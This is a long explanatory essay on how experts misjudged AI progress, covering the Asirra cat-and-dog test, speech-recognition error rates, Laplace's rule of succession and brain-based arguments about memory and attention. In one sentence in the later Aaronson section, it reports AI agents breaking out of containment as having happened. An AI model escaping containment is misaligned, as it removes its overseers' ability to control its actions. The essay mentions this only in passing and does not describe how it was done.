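They probably went wrong by thinking about how hard it is to recognise an animal. Asirra's task was much easier, because every picture showed either a cat or a dog, and a program could beat chance by exploiting any difference between the two groups of pictures. If dogs appear on grass more often than cats do, for instance, a program that detects green has an advantage even if it cannot find the dog. Finding out how accurate a program can get from such differences requires collecting several thousand labelled pictures and trying it.

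The designers' number makes them sound more dogmatic than they were. In their patent application, filed in September 2007, they expected programs to do better on these pictures as machine vision improved, and they presented the limit on attempts as a response. Elson's broader statement, that people were far better than computers at telling cats from dogs, was also true when he made it. It was still true of Golle's program, which got about one photograph in six wrong, compared with about one in 65 for people.

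### Pose, lighting and background

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour at each point. If a cat moves slightly to the left or someone switches on a lamp, most of the numbers around the cat change, although any person would see the same cat. The grids for a cat and a dog photographed on the same sofa may be more alike than the grids for the same cat in two different rooms. Douceur said in 2007 that the task was hard because computers were "tripped up" by different angles, lighting, backgrounds and positions.

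Cats and dogs are also difficult to recognize because, unlike bicycles, they change shape. A cat may be curled up, stretched out or halfway through a jump.

Until about 2012, engineers dealt with this variation using hand-designed features, which are measurements chosen in advance because they should stay the same when irrelevant things change. The total amount of brown in a picture doesn't change when a brown dog moves, but it does change under a yellow lamp. The dog's outline stays the same under the lamp but changes with the dog's pose. To handle all these changes at once, an engineer had to think of a measurement for each one and then find a way to combine them.

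The best result of this kind on Asirra's photographs came in 2012 from *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues. Their program looked for faces, because an animal's face changes shape much less than its body. It described a face as one large template joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller ones, each of which matched a pattern of edges. It then looked for the position where the templates fitted the picture well without stretching the springs too far. One such model searched for cat faces and another for dog faces, and a support vector machine compared the two scores. The program got 92.9% of the photographs right, which the team estimated would give it a 42% chance of passing Asirra's test on a single try.

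This was a big improvement on Golle's program without deep learning, but it took a lot of human insight and labour. People had to notice that faces were the part to look for and draw a box around each animal's head in the training pictures. On the team's own collection of pictures, the face models alone got 94.2% right. Texture measurements from the whole picture got only 82.6%, very close to Golle's figure.

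Parikh and Zitnick (2010) had already found evidence that features were the weak point. They gave people and programs the same measurements of pictures, disguised so that the people could not use what they knew about the world. The people learned no better than standard programs did. Among the programs, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the choice of learning method or the amount of training data.

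### How a network learns its own features

The networks that became standard after AlexNet are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. In a row of four points with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, a dark area meets a light one. A filter that subtracts each point from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 0, and the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one step to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1 and the filter gives 0, 0, 1. A later step that keeps only the largest result gets 1 both times, so it detects the edge wherever it is. Brightening every point by the same amount, for example to 1, 1, 2, 2, does not change the differences.

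Engineers had used filters like this for decades, but in a deep network, training rather than a person sets the filter's numbers (here −1 and +1), which are parameters. The next layer applies filters to the results of the first, so one of its units may come to respond where two edges meet at a point, as at the tip of a cat's ear. Some units may respond to an ear seen from the front and others to one seen from the side, and a unit in a later layer can respond to either.

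Training works better with varied photographs. If every training picture showed a cat from the front, the network could learn features that fail on a cat in profile. When the pictures show cats from all sides, in bright and dim rooms, such features cause errors, and training changes them. The differences in pose and lighting that made the task look so hard in 2007 are useful in training if there are enough labelled examples to cover them. Petfinder's volunteers had supplied millions of labels, which made Asirra possible, but someone could also have used them to train a program to beat it.

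In autumn 2013 Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis contests, held one using Asirra's photographs. The organisers gave Golle's 82.7% as the state of the art, apparently overlooking the work of Parkhi and colleagues. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun's, used a deep convolutional network and got 98.9% right (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014). The chance of getting 12 photographs in a row right was now 0.989^12, or about 88%.

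| | Correct per photograph | Chance of getting all 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| Experts' estimate, 2007 | 60% | 1 in 459 |
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | about 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | 92.9% | about 42% |
| Sermanet, 2014 | 98.9% | about 88% |
| People, 2007 (estimated from two-set failures) | about 98.5% | about 83% |

Sermanet's program was about as accurate as the people who had tried Asirra. The comparison is rough, because those people were hurrying through a web form and may have seen harder pictures. But a test can't be used to distinguish programs from people if both pass it equally often.

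The task soon became an exercise for beginners. The second-place entry in the contest apparently took its features from a ready-made network built at Berkeley. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* later described a similar approach on a rented computer. A ready-made network took 22 minutes and 48 seconds to turn 25,000 photographs into features, and a simple program took another 36 seconds to learn which features indicated which animal. The program correctly labeled 98.9% of the photographs kept out of training, though these were not the ones used to judge the contest.

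### Could a program pass the test without seeing?

A high score on a set of photographs, such as Golle's, may not prove that a program can recognise objects in the real world. In 2008 the neuroscientists Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo argued in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* that the standard benchmarks of the day did not test this ability. They built a deliberately crude program, modelled on an early stage of visual processing in the brain, that matched or beat the best systems on a popular set of photographs. But it failed to tell cars from planes once the objects varied enough in position, size and angle. The benchmark photographs had varied too little to expose this weakness.

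Shamir (2008) found a similar problem in collections of photographs used to test face recognition. He cut a small piece of background from each picture, with no face, hair or clothing in it, and gave a program only these nearly blank scraps. For many collections, the program still identified people much more often than chance, presumably because photographs of the same person had been taken under the same conditions.

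Both findings count against optimists as well as sceptics. A rising score could mean that programs were getting better at recognising what was in a picture, or only at exploiting the quirks of one collection. Asirra's photographs came from thousands of shelters, so they varied much more than most collections, but they all showed pets up for adoption.

A network will learn any feature that reduces its errors in training, including the colour of the background, so deep learning did not remove the problem. Researchers later built a test, ObjectNet, to break such accidental links, such as the one between an object and the place where people usually photograph it. AIhub recounts that the test revealed a gap between models' performance on the usual datasets and in real use, and that models improved after developers began working on the gap. The strongest evidence that networks had learned more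 than the quirks of one collection is that the same method kept winning on very different collections, including ImageNet.

### Machine vision in 2026

Phones can now routinely tell cats from dogs in photographs. The leading language models accept pictures as well as text and can describe what is happening in an ordinary photograph, which is the test Koch and Tononi proposed in 2008. They can also read a handwritten note or explain a chart.

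Computers can still fail at judgements that a child would find easy, especially when a picture shows something unusual. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues asked leading models to count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models could state the normal numbers, but on the altered pictures they averaged only about 17% correct. Most of their wrong answers gave the number for the ordinary version. Asking them to check their answers hardly helped.

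Models also had trouble reading clocks with hands. In ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar published in September 2025, people read 89% of the clock faces correctly and the best of 11 models read 13%. Models have improved a good deal since both tests, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do at the end of 2026. But the mistakes on the altered animals resemble the weakness that Pinto and Shamir found in 2008. A model that has learned that dogs have four legs will be right about nearly every photograph of a dog, even if it doesn't count the legs.

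## Was slow past progress evidence of slow future progress?

By 2007, decades of work on computer vision had produced only modest results, yet within seven years a program could sort cats from dogs about as well as people could. Kassan, Aaronson and Fortner looked at similarly modest records and expected progress to stay slow. They used the argument from slow progress, the inference that a problem will stay unsolved because decades of work have not solved it.

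### Three versions of the argument

Kassan compared AI with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, airlines were carrying passengers worldwide, aircraft had played a decisive part in two world wars, and pilots had broken the sound barrier. Fifty years of work on human-level AI had produced nothing comparable.

But Kassan timed aviation from its first success and AI from its first attempts. The English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and fifty years later nobody had flown in a powered one. By Kassan's test, a sceptic in 1849 could have called flight a mirage. The aviation example also shows how fast a field can move once it has a method that works. If AlexNet gave AI such a method in 2012, AI in 2026 is at about the stage aviation had reached in 1917, 14 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

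Aaronson's version, in *The Singularity Is Far*, was more careful. He saw plenty of exciting progress in AI, and he rejected the idea that a field must be either failing or on course to reach its goal within a lifetime. His main reason was an analogy from his own field with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He wrote that he did not spend his life on it because there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody could answer either, and he thought human-level AI was in the same position. He guessed that it would take centuries or millennia, and doubted that Kurzweil's singularity would come before 2045 "or even 2300". He cut the words about black swans from his first draft because he thought they might confuse people, then restored them after a reader objected to the guess.

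Fortner cited measurements of speech recognition, whose accuracy he said had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people managed up to 98%. More data and faster computers had made no difference, he wrote, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the same in 2006. Programs used statistics to pick the most likely words, so they could mistake "recognize speech" for "wreck a nice beach". People had once expected speech recognition to lead to AI, but Fortner concluded that AI would have to come first.

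### Did speech recognition stop improving in 2001?

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Transcribing "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" replaces two words and adds two more, for an error rate of 200%. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an error rate of roughly 20%.

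Fortner's chart came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the field's regular tests. Within days Mark Bahner, a reader of the economics blog Econlib (2010), objected that Fortner had reproduced only one of NIST's curves. That curve covered Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and ended in 2002, so it could not show a plateau lasting until 2010. Another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and still showed improvement.

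NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of telephone conversations in 2003 and October 2004, so Fortner's claim that the institute last tested conversational speech in 2002 is wrong. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports an error rate of 13.5% for the team's 2004 entry. That was a relative reduction of 22.8% from its previous year's system, which implies that the earlier system got about 17.5% of words wrong. Another team lowered its error rate on the 2003 test from 20.4% to 16.1%, using better techniques and about ten times as much training data. That result is hard to reconcile with Fortner's remark that more data made no difference.

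DARPA was funding this work and had set a very demanding target. According to *STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004), it wanted errors on telephone conversations to fall to a fifth of their initial level in five years, or by about 27% a year. The agency was to decide whether to continue based on whether teams met its targets. Prasad and colleagues fell a little short of that pace but still cut errors substantially. After 2004, NIST's tests in this series used recordings of meetings, so the series has no later results for telephone calls.

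People in the speech industry also replied to Fortner. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Roberto Pieraccini of the company SpeechCycle wrote that DARPA had changed its priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had started a large project to interpret speech and text in several languages. He guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe". He also argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task, since programs already got well over 90% of words right in narrow tasks. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which made the dictation program Dragon, had said much the same in a comment on Fortner's post. Both men had products to defend, but they were right about accuracy figures, because taking dictation from one speaker with a close microphone is a different task from transcribing a conversation.

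The 80% figure spread anyway. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated it in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, and added that his phone had just turned "balloon boy" into "blue boy". But he also described a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and got gibberish, such as "it tries to oven" for "it tries to understand". The man tried again in 2008, and after five minutes of training on his voice, the program got all but two words right. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* pointed out that Fortner had paid little attention to phones, which people were already using for voice searches.

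### From deep networks to human parity

The smarter method appeared a year after Fortner's post. Speech programs of the 2000s used one component to estimate which speech sound each moment of a recording resembled, and another to estimate which sounds were likely to follow. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu used a deep network for the first job and kept much of the older system. On the same telephone calls, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Seide, Li and Yu worked at Microsoft, where, according to Fortner, no speech project still aimed at human levels.

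These error rates are higher than the 13.5% of 2004, but the tests were different. The 2004 system took 18 times the length of a recording to transcribe it. The 2011 program went through each call once and did not adjust for the speaker.

In 2016 Microsoft's researchers announced in *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their program had caught up with people at transcribing telephone calls. The professional transcribers they tested got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard, a standard set of calls, and 11.3% on CallHome, another standard set, made up of calls between friends and relatives. The program got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong. Fortner's human standard of 98% accuracy was therefore also too high for this kind of speech.

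Other researchers soon questioned the comparison. Microsoft reported in 2017 that another group, using several transcribers and a more careful procedure, had measured human error on Switchboard at 5.1%. Microsoft's next system matched that figure the same year. As error rates fell, mistakes in the official transcripts began to matter. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected mistakes in those transcripts and changed the scoring rules, and the best research system's error rate dropped to 2.3%. With error rates this low, a half-point difference between a person and a program doesn't mean much.

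The more serious objection is that Switchboard is an easy test compared with everyday speech. Ian Beaver collected other results in 2022 for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Commercial services got 14–18% of words wrong on podcasts by native speakers, and 32–59% wrong with non-native speakers. For people with speech disorders, error rates were 78–89%. Beaver also complained that the measure counts every word equally, even though typing "uh" for "a" does little harm while another single error can ruin a command. He added that Microsoft's team had openly said that parity on one test did not mean parity everywhere.

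In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) credited deep learning with a large and steady fall in errors between 2010 and 2020, and expected smaller gains in the next decade. CodeSOTA's overview *Speech Recognition*, online in April 2026, gives error rates below 5% for clean English, and two or three times higher with background noise or strong accents. Programs still have trouble with medical and legal terms, and with people who switch languages mid-sentence.

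Fortner was wrong about the plateau and about what would follow, but he was right that computers were much worse than people at recognizing unrestricted speech, and for some speakers they still are.

### What speech researchers expected

Many specialists in 2009 were about as gloomy as Fortner. Every six years, Roger K. Moore of the University of Sheffield had been asking researchers at a speech recognition workshop when they thought various things would happen. He concluded from the first three surveys, in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011), that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". The workshop's organisers had kept the 1997 results out of print for years because they worried about how funding agencies would react. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the answers from all five surveys.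 The table shows two of the questions.

| Survey | Replies | Transcription as accurate as an average person's: median date | Said "never" | Most text created by dictation: median date | Said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | not asked | not asked |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 2100 | 47% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | never | 56% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 2050 | 21% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 2050 | 5% |

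Between 1997 and 2009, the expected date for human-level transcription moved 15 years later. Researchers seem to have reacted to slow progress much as Fortner did, by expecting it to stay slow. If Microsoft's 2016 result on Switchboard counts as human-level transcription, the 1997 group's forecast was the closest. The median answer was 2030 in 2015, a year before that result, and 2030 again in 2021, so most of those who replied in 2021 apparently did not think that success on Switchboard settled the question. Only 21 people answered in 2021, so this is weak evidence. The 2009 survey found no link between how long people had worked in the field and how optimistic they were.

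### What fifty years without success can show

A flat error curve reflects a particular method and the data and computing power its users have, not how hard the problem is. Seide and colleagues eliminated a third of the errors on the same recordings by changing one component. Fortner wrote that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end", and he accepted that another way existed. But he assumed it would be harder because it would have to imitate how the brain processes language. The alternative turned out to be fairly easy for people with the right hardware.

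Kassan's and Aaronson's forecasts were about human-level AI, for which there was no error curve, only a long run of years without success. There is a standard way to ask what such a run implies. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect from a repeated trial when nothing is known about it except past results. Suppose that every year has the same chance of success, *p*, and that at the start every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *n* years of failure will be followed by *m* more:

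(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

In 2006 *n* was 50, so the rule gave about a 72% chance (51/71) that failure would continue for the next 20 years, and about a 28% chance of success. Counting in decades instead of years gives a similar chance of success, 25%. The chance of success reaches 50% after 51 years. Applied in 2008, when Aaronson was writing, the rule gives only a 15% chance that human-level AI would not arrive before 2300.

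Laplace's rule ignores everything else people know about AI, so 28% is not a serious forecast. It only shows how much pessimism the past record alone could justify, which is far less than "never", the answer that 41% of voters chose at AI@50.

Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that AI will never succeed. Someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance that AI is impossible, and otherwise accepts Laplace's assumptions, should be 98% sure of it after fifty failures. But this is only because those assumptions are so optimistic. They imply a 50% chance of success in the first year, which fifty failures make implausible. A more sensible alternative to "impossible" is a 1% chance each year. Fifty failures would then be quite likely (60%), and the same person should end up only 62% sure that AI is impossible. Yet a 1% chance each year also means a 63% chance of success within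 a century. Fifty years of failure are only weak evidence for "impossible" over a 1% annual chance, so anyone who said "never" needed some other reason. Aaronson acknowledged that he had none, writing that even the nerds' rapture was compatible with all known laws of physics.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Aaronson in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*. He also rejected Kurzweil's method, because growth in computing power could not show when a discovery would be made, but he thought this meant nobody could predict well whether AI was near or far. He accused Aaronson of "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He argued that a problem feels hard until someone knows how to solve it, and that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible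 even when they were five years off.

Aaronson replied that he was only guessing, as anyone who thinks in probabilities has to. He disputed the atomic energy example, because physicists in the 1930s had understood fairly quickly that a bomb was possible and roughly what it would take. He thought their main disagreement was over the word "key". He saw AI as more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys".

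The evidence has gone against him on that point. Vision and speech had separate specialists with separate techniques, and deep learning transformed both fields within a few years. But Yudkowsky's view wasn't right either, since AlexNet was mostly a much larger version of an old kind of network.

Another reader, William Newman, got further by asking why progress had been slow. He suspected that computers were not powerful enough yet. Engineers, he wrote, had usually worked out a design within about ten years of getting affordable hardware for it. He asked how many of AI's successes could have run on machines ten years older. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, suitable hardware would arrive by about 2018 and human-level AI within another decade. Newman had identified the obstacle that mattered for AlexNet, a lack of computing power, though his deadline for human-level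 AI is still more than a year away.

### How Aaronson changed his mind

In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", so for all he knew AI might take thousands of years. When critics brought this up in 2023, he admitted in a blog post, *On being wrong about AI*, that he should have taken seriously the possibility of enormous change within a decade. But he argued that hardly anyone had foreseen what neural networks would do from about 2012, and that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict it.

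He thought he had handled his ignorance badly, by demanding proof from people who predicted a dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay much the same. He concluded that nobody should use "radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the second view. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2008. A guess of "centuries or millennia" sounds modest, but it rules out the next fifty years almost as firmly as a confident forecast would.

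In the comments, Misha Belkin, who works on machine learning theory, described a different mistake. In 2010 he and his colleagues believed they understood learning fairly well, and their theory suggested that such progress would be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He wrote that they had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

Aaronson has had to revise his views several times since. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could help him when he got stuck on a proof but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) listed events that sceptical computer scientists of about 2006 would have accepted as reasons to panic, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. These things had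 now happened. He mocked people who say that no one ever denied they would, and added, "I *did* deny it".

In 2008, Aaronson suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less would mark an intelligence greater than ours. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he woke on 20 November 2026 to the news that Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof from Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether an AI would need several more years to do this, and he had told them not to be sure of such things any more.

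### Where progress stayed slow

For dictation, the pessimists have been right so far. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by speaking to computers by 2009. The speech researchers' median answer was 2100 in 2003. In 2021 it was 2050, still decades away, even though recognition had become far more accurate. Accuracy was evidently not the only obstacle. Atwood had asked whether even perfect recognition would beat a keyboard, and imagined an office where everyone talked to their computers all day. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports similar concerns from its respondents, who mentioned privacy and the trouble many people have forming clear sentences as they speak. Better software does little to solve these problems. Household robots have also improved slowly, but more because of the limits of their hands than because of people's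 habits.

Slow past progress is better evidence of slow future progress when its cause is known and likely to last. Where the cause was a shortage of data or computing power, as with speech, anyone who could see the shortage ending had reason to expect faster progress.

P versus NP, which Aaronson used as a model for AI in 2008, is still open 55 years after Stephen Cook posed it. A June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) repeated his reasoning almost exactly. It advised anyone hoping to settle the question with AI to try some "galactically simpler" problems first, and predicted that they would fail at those too. For half a century, slow past progress on P versus NP has reliably predicted slow future progress, but that may soon change. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Bill Gasarch (2026), who co-writes the blog, recalls his forecasts for the unique games conjecture,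 another question about how hard certain problems are for computers. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too optimistic. In January 2026 he expected one in ten to twenty years, but it came seven months later.

In November OpenAI's AI proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP. He was even more shocked that an AI could prove any limit of this kind than he was by the answer.

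## Did AI need a brain's wiring or a brain's kind of memory?

AI's slow progress could not show that human-level AI was impossible, so people who believed it was impossible needed another reason. Several authors offered the argument from biological architecture. The brain was the only intelligent thing anyone knew of, and computers were very unlike it, so these authors concluded that a machine would have to share some particular feature of the brain, such as its chemistry or its way of storing memories, to match it. But brains differ from computers in countless ways, and listing the differences does not show which of them make brains intelligent.

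### Hawkins and the cortex

Some optimists believed this too. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, started a company in 2005 to build machines modelled on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In a talk at Princeton that February, Hawkins (2005) said that the brain was "not a computer, but a memory system" that remembers sequences of events and uses them to predict what comes next. His book *On Intelligence* defined intelligence as the brain's capacity "to predict the future by analogy to the past" (quoted in IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin, 2006).

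In an article for IEEE Spectrum, reposted as *Learn Like A Human* (2007), Hawkins complained that computer scientists had spent fifty years ignoring the brain. Even neural networks, he wrote, started from "a highly simplistic view" of how it works. He was struck that the cortex looks nearly the same everywhere, although different parts handle vision, language and movement. This suggested to him that one method of learning could do all these jobs. His company's software, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, imitated the cortex's layout.

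Hawkins was right that prediction would be important and that one general method would take over vision, speech and language. Learning to predict the next piece of text taught language models a great deal more than prediction. The general method, though, came from the simplistic networks he had criticised. His own software found some uses, such as spotting unusual events in streams of data, but it never rivalled deep learning at recognising pictures or handling language.

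Others who worked on AI had also expected the answer to come from neuroscience. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google recalled in Long Now's *What is Intelligence?* that he had hoped studying brains would reveal the trick behind real intelligence. "I was wrong," he said. He first suspected this when he saw what the new models could produce.

### Synapses, worms and flies

Kassan opened his article in Skeptic with Hawkins's company, whose plan he thought futile. Without a detailed chemical model of the synapse, he wrote, there was "no hope of modeling how the brain works". Real synapses use different chemicals and run at different speeds, sometimes at more than a thousand cycles a second. He thought describing a single synapse might take millions of numbers, while an artificial network uses one number for each connection. Nobody knew how the brain's other cells, the glia, affected its neurons.

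His best evidence was the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Biologists had studied it for some forty years and mapped its whole nervous system, but nobody had built a working computer model of it. The human cortex has about 100 million times as many neurons as the worm.

These facts were correct, and later work confirmed that real neurons are complicated. In 2021 neuroscientists in Jerusalem trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. But Kassan's sentence was about modelling the brain, which is a different project from building a machine that can do what people do. To connect the two, he dismissed artificial neurons as little better than logic gates. That argument failed, because AlexNet and the large language models work with one number per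 connection and no chemistry.

Models of simple animals have since improved a lot, but slowly. In December 2024 a group in Beijing published a detailed simulation of much of the worm's nervous system, connected to a simulated body that wriggles towards food. The wiring map had been available since 1986. It shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or whether one excites or inhibits the other, so modellers have to work these out from other measurements.

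The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and in October 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult's, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A companion study turned the diagram into a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and set off feeding. It did this without any detailed chemistry of the synapse, so Kassan's claim looks too strong even for modelling brains. However, neither simulation learns from experience, and each covers only a small part of what the living animal does.

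AI advanced without a brain's wiring or a brain's kind of memory. By the time the fly's wiring diagram appeared, AlexNet was twelve years old and hundreds of millions of people had used a language model.

### Freeman and memory without compartments

Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, made a subtler claim about memory. He recorded electrical activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. Every neuron in the bulb took part in the response to every smell. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns of activity for smells it already knew also changed.

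Freeman concluded in a 1995 book that everything in a brain's memory has to shift slightly whenever something new is added. In a computer, he wrote, "each item has a compartment, and new items don't change the old ones". Dreyfus quoted the passage in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) to support his argument that machines could not grasp what matters in a situation.

It is a good description of a computer's disk. Saving a new photograph leaves the old ones unchanged. But a program can use the disk and the chips to imitate a different kind of store. Freeman did this himself when he programmed his model of the rabbit's brain on a digital computer, as Dreyfus reports.

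When any neural network learns from one example, its answers for others can change too. Freeman thought computers lacked this property. The small network described earlier, which learned to recognise a handwritten seven, had two weights. One step of training on a picture with inputs of 1 and 0.5 moved the weights from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.32 and 0.46. That step also changed the network's output for a second picture, which had inputs of 0.5 and 1 and played no part in the step. The output was 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 before the step and 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.62 afterwards.

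The size of the change depends on how alike the pictures are. Their overlap is the sum of the products of their corresponding inputs: 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The training step added 0.12 times the first picture's inputs to the weights, so the second picture's output rises by 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. A third picture with inputs of 0 and 0.5 has an overlap of only 0.25 with the first, so its output rises by 0.03.

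Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, give the general result for a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. After *N* steps of training, its output for an input *x* is

output = (output before training) + Σ (*x* · *x*ₙ) *e*ₙ

where *x*ₙ is the input at step *n*, *e*ₙ is the correction made at that step, *x* · *x*ₙ is the overlap just described, and Σ means adding up over all *N* steps. The layer's answer to anything therefore depends on every example it has ever trained on, with the most similar ones counting most. The store has no compartments. Gershman and colleagues add that, in a sense, such a layer never forgets an example, although later training can make the trace impossible to retrieve.

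Researchers had known about such networks for years when Freeman published his book, and they worried that new learning changed what the networks had already stored too much. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set. They called this catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting.

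New facts also leak into old knowledge in large language models. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught models new information using 1,320 unusual texts. A model that had learned a new fact would sometimes apply it where it made no sense, as if someone who had read about a blue banana began calling other fruit blue. This happens because the models don't store facts separately. The researchers could predict the strength of the effect from the probability the model assigned to the text's key word before training. Two changes to the training method reduced the effect by 50–95%, and the models still learned the new facts.

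### Attention as lookup by resemblance

The second of Chatham's ten differences was about how the brain finds a memory. An ordinary computer fetches an item by its address, a number that identifies where it is stored. The brain has content-addressable memory, which finds an item by its resemblance to a cue. Chatham wrote that thinking of a fox may bring to mind other clever animals, or people hunting on horseback. He compared this to having Google built in, and granted that computers could do something similar by building and searching huge indices.

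Language models found a more direct way. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, lets the model use earlier parts of a text when it processes a new word. For each earlier word, the network calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is for finding the word again, and the value holds the information to pass on. For the new word, the network calculates a third list, the query, which acts as the cue. Training sets the parameters that produce all three. The formula is

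Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. *QK*ᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, using the same overlap as before. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. This gives positive weights that add up to 1.

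Suppose a text has mentioned a fox, a dog and a barn, and the next sentence is about a vixen. The query for "vixen" is (2, 1, 0, 1). Each key has four entries, so √*d* is 2. To keep the example small, each value is a single number that measures how red the thing is.

| Stored item | Key | Overlap with query | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.844 | 10 |
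| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.114 | 4 |
| Barn | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.042 | 0 |

The last step multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results: 0.844 × 10 + 0.114 × 4 + 0.042 × 0 = 8.9. This gives the model evidence that the vixen is red, because "vixen" resembles "fox" and the fox was red. The chip still stores each key at an address, but the program does not need the fox's address. It compares the cue with every key in the store and takes most of its answer from the closest match. In a real model, each key often has 128 numbers, and each layer runs many such lookups in parallel.

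This kind of memory is also much older than the transformer. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that could recover a complete stored pattern from a damaged or partial one, so a program with content-addressable memory existed 25 years before Chatham's list. Its capacity was small, at about 0.138 patterns per unit with a few errors in recall. A network with 1,000 units could therefore hold about 138 patterns.

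Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version whose capacity grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. It usually finds the right pattern in one step, using the rule

new state = *X* softmax(*β* *X*ᵀ*ξ*)

where *ξ* is the cue, the columns of *X* are the stored patterns, and *β* controls how strongly the closest match wins. They proved that this is the transformer's attention. If *β* is 1/√*d*, and learned parameters convert the text into cues, keys and values, the two formulas are the same. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from that equivalence and uses a more general Hopfield network to design a new kind of attention layer.

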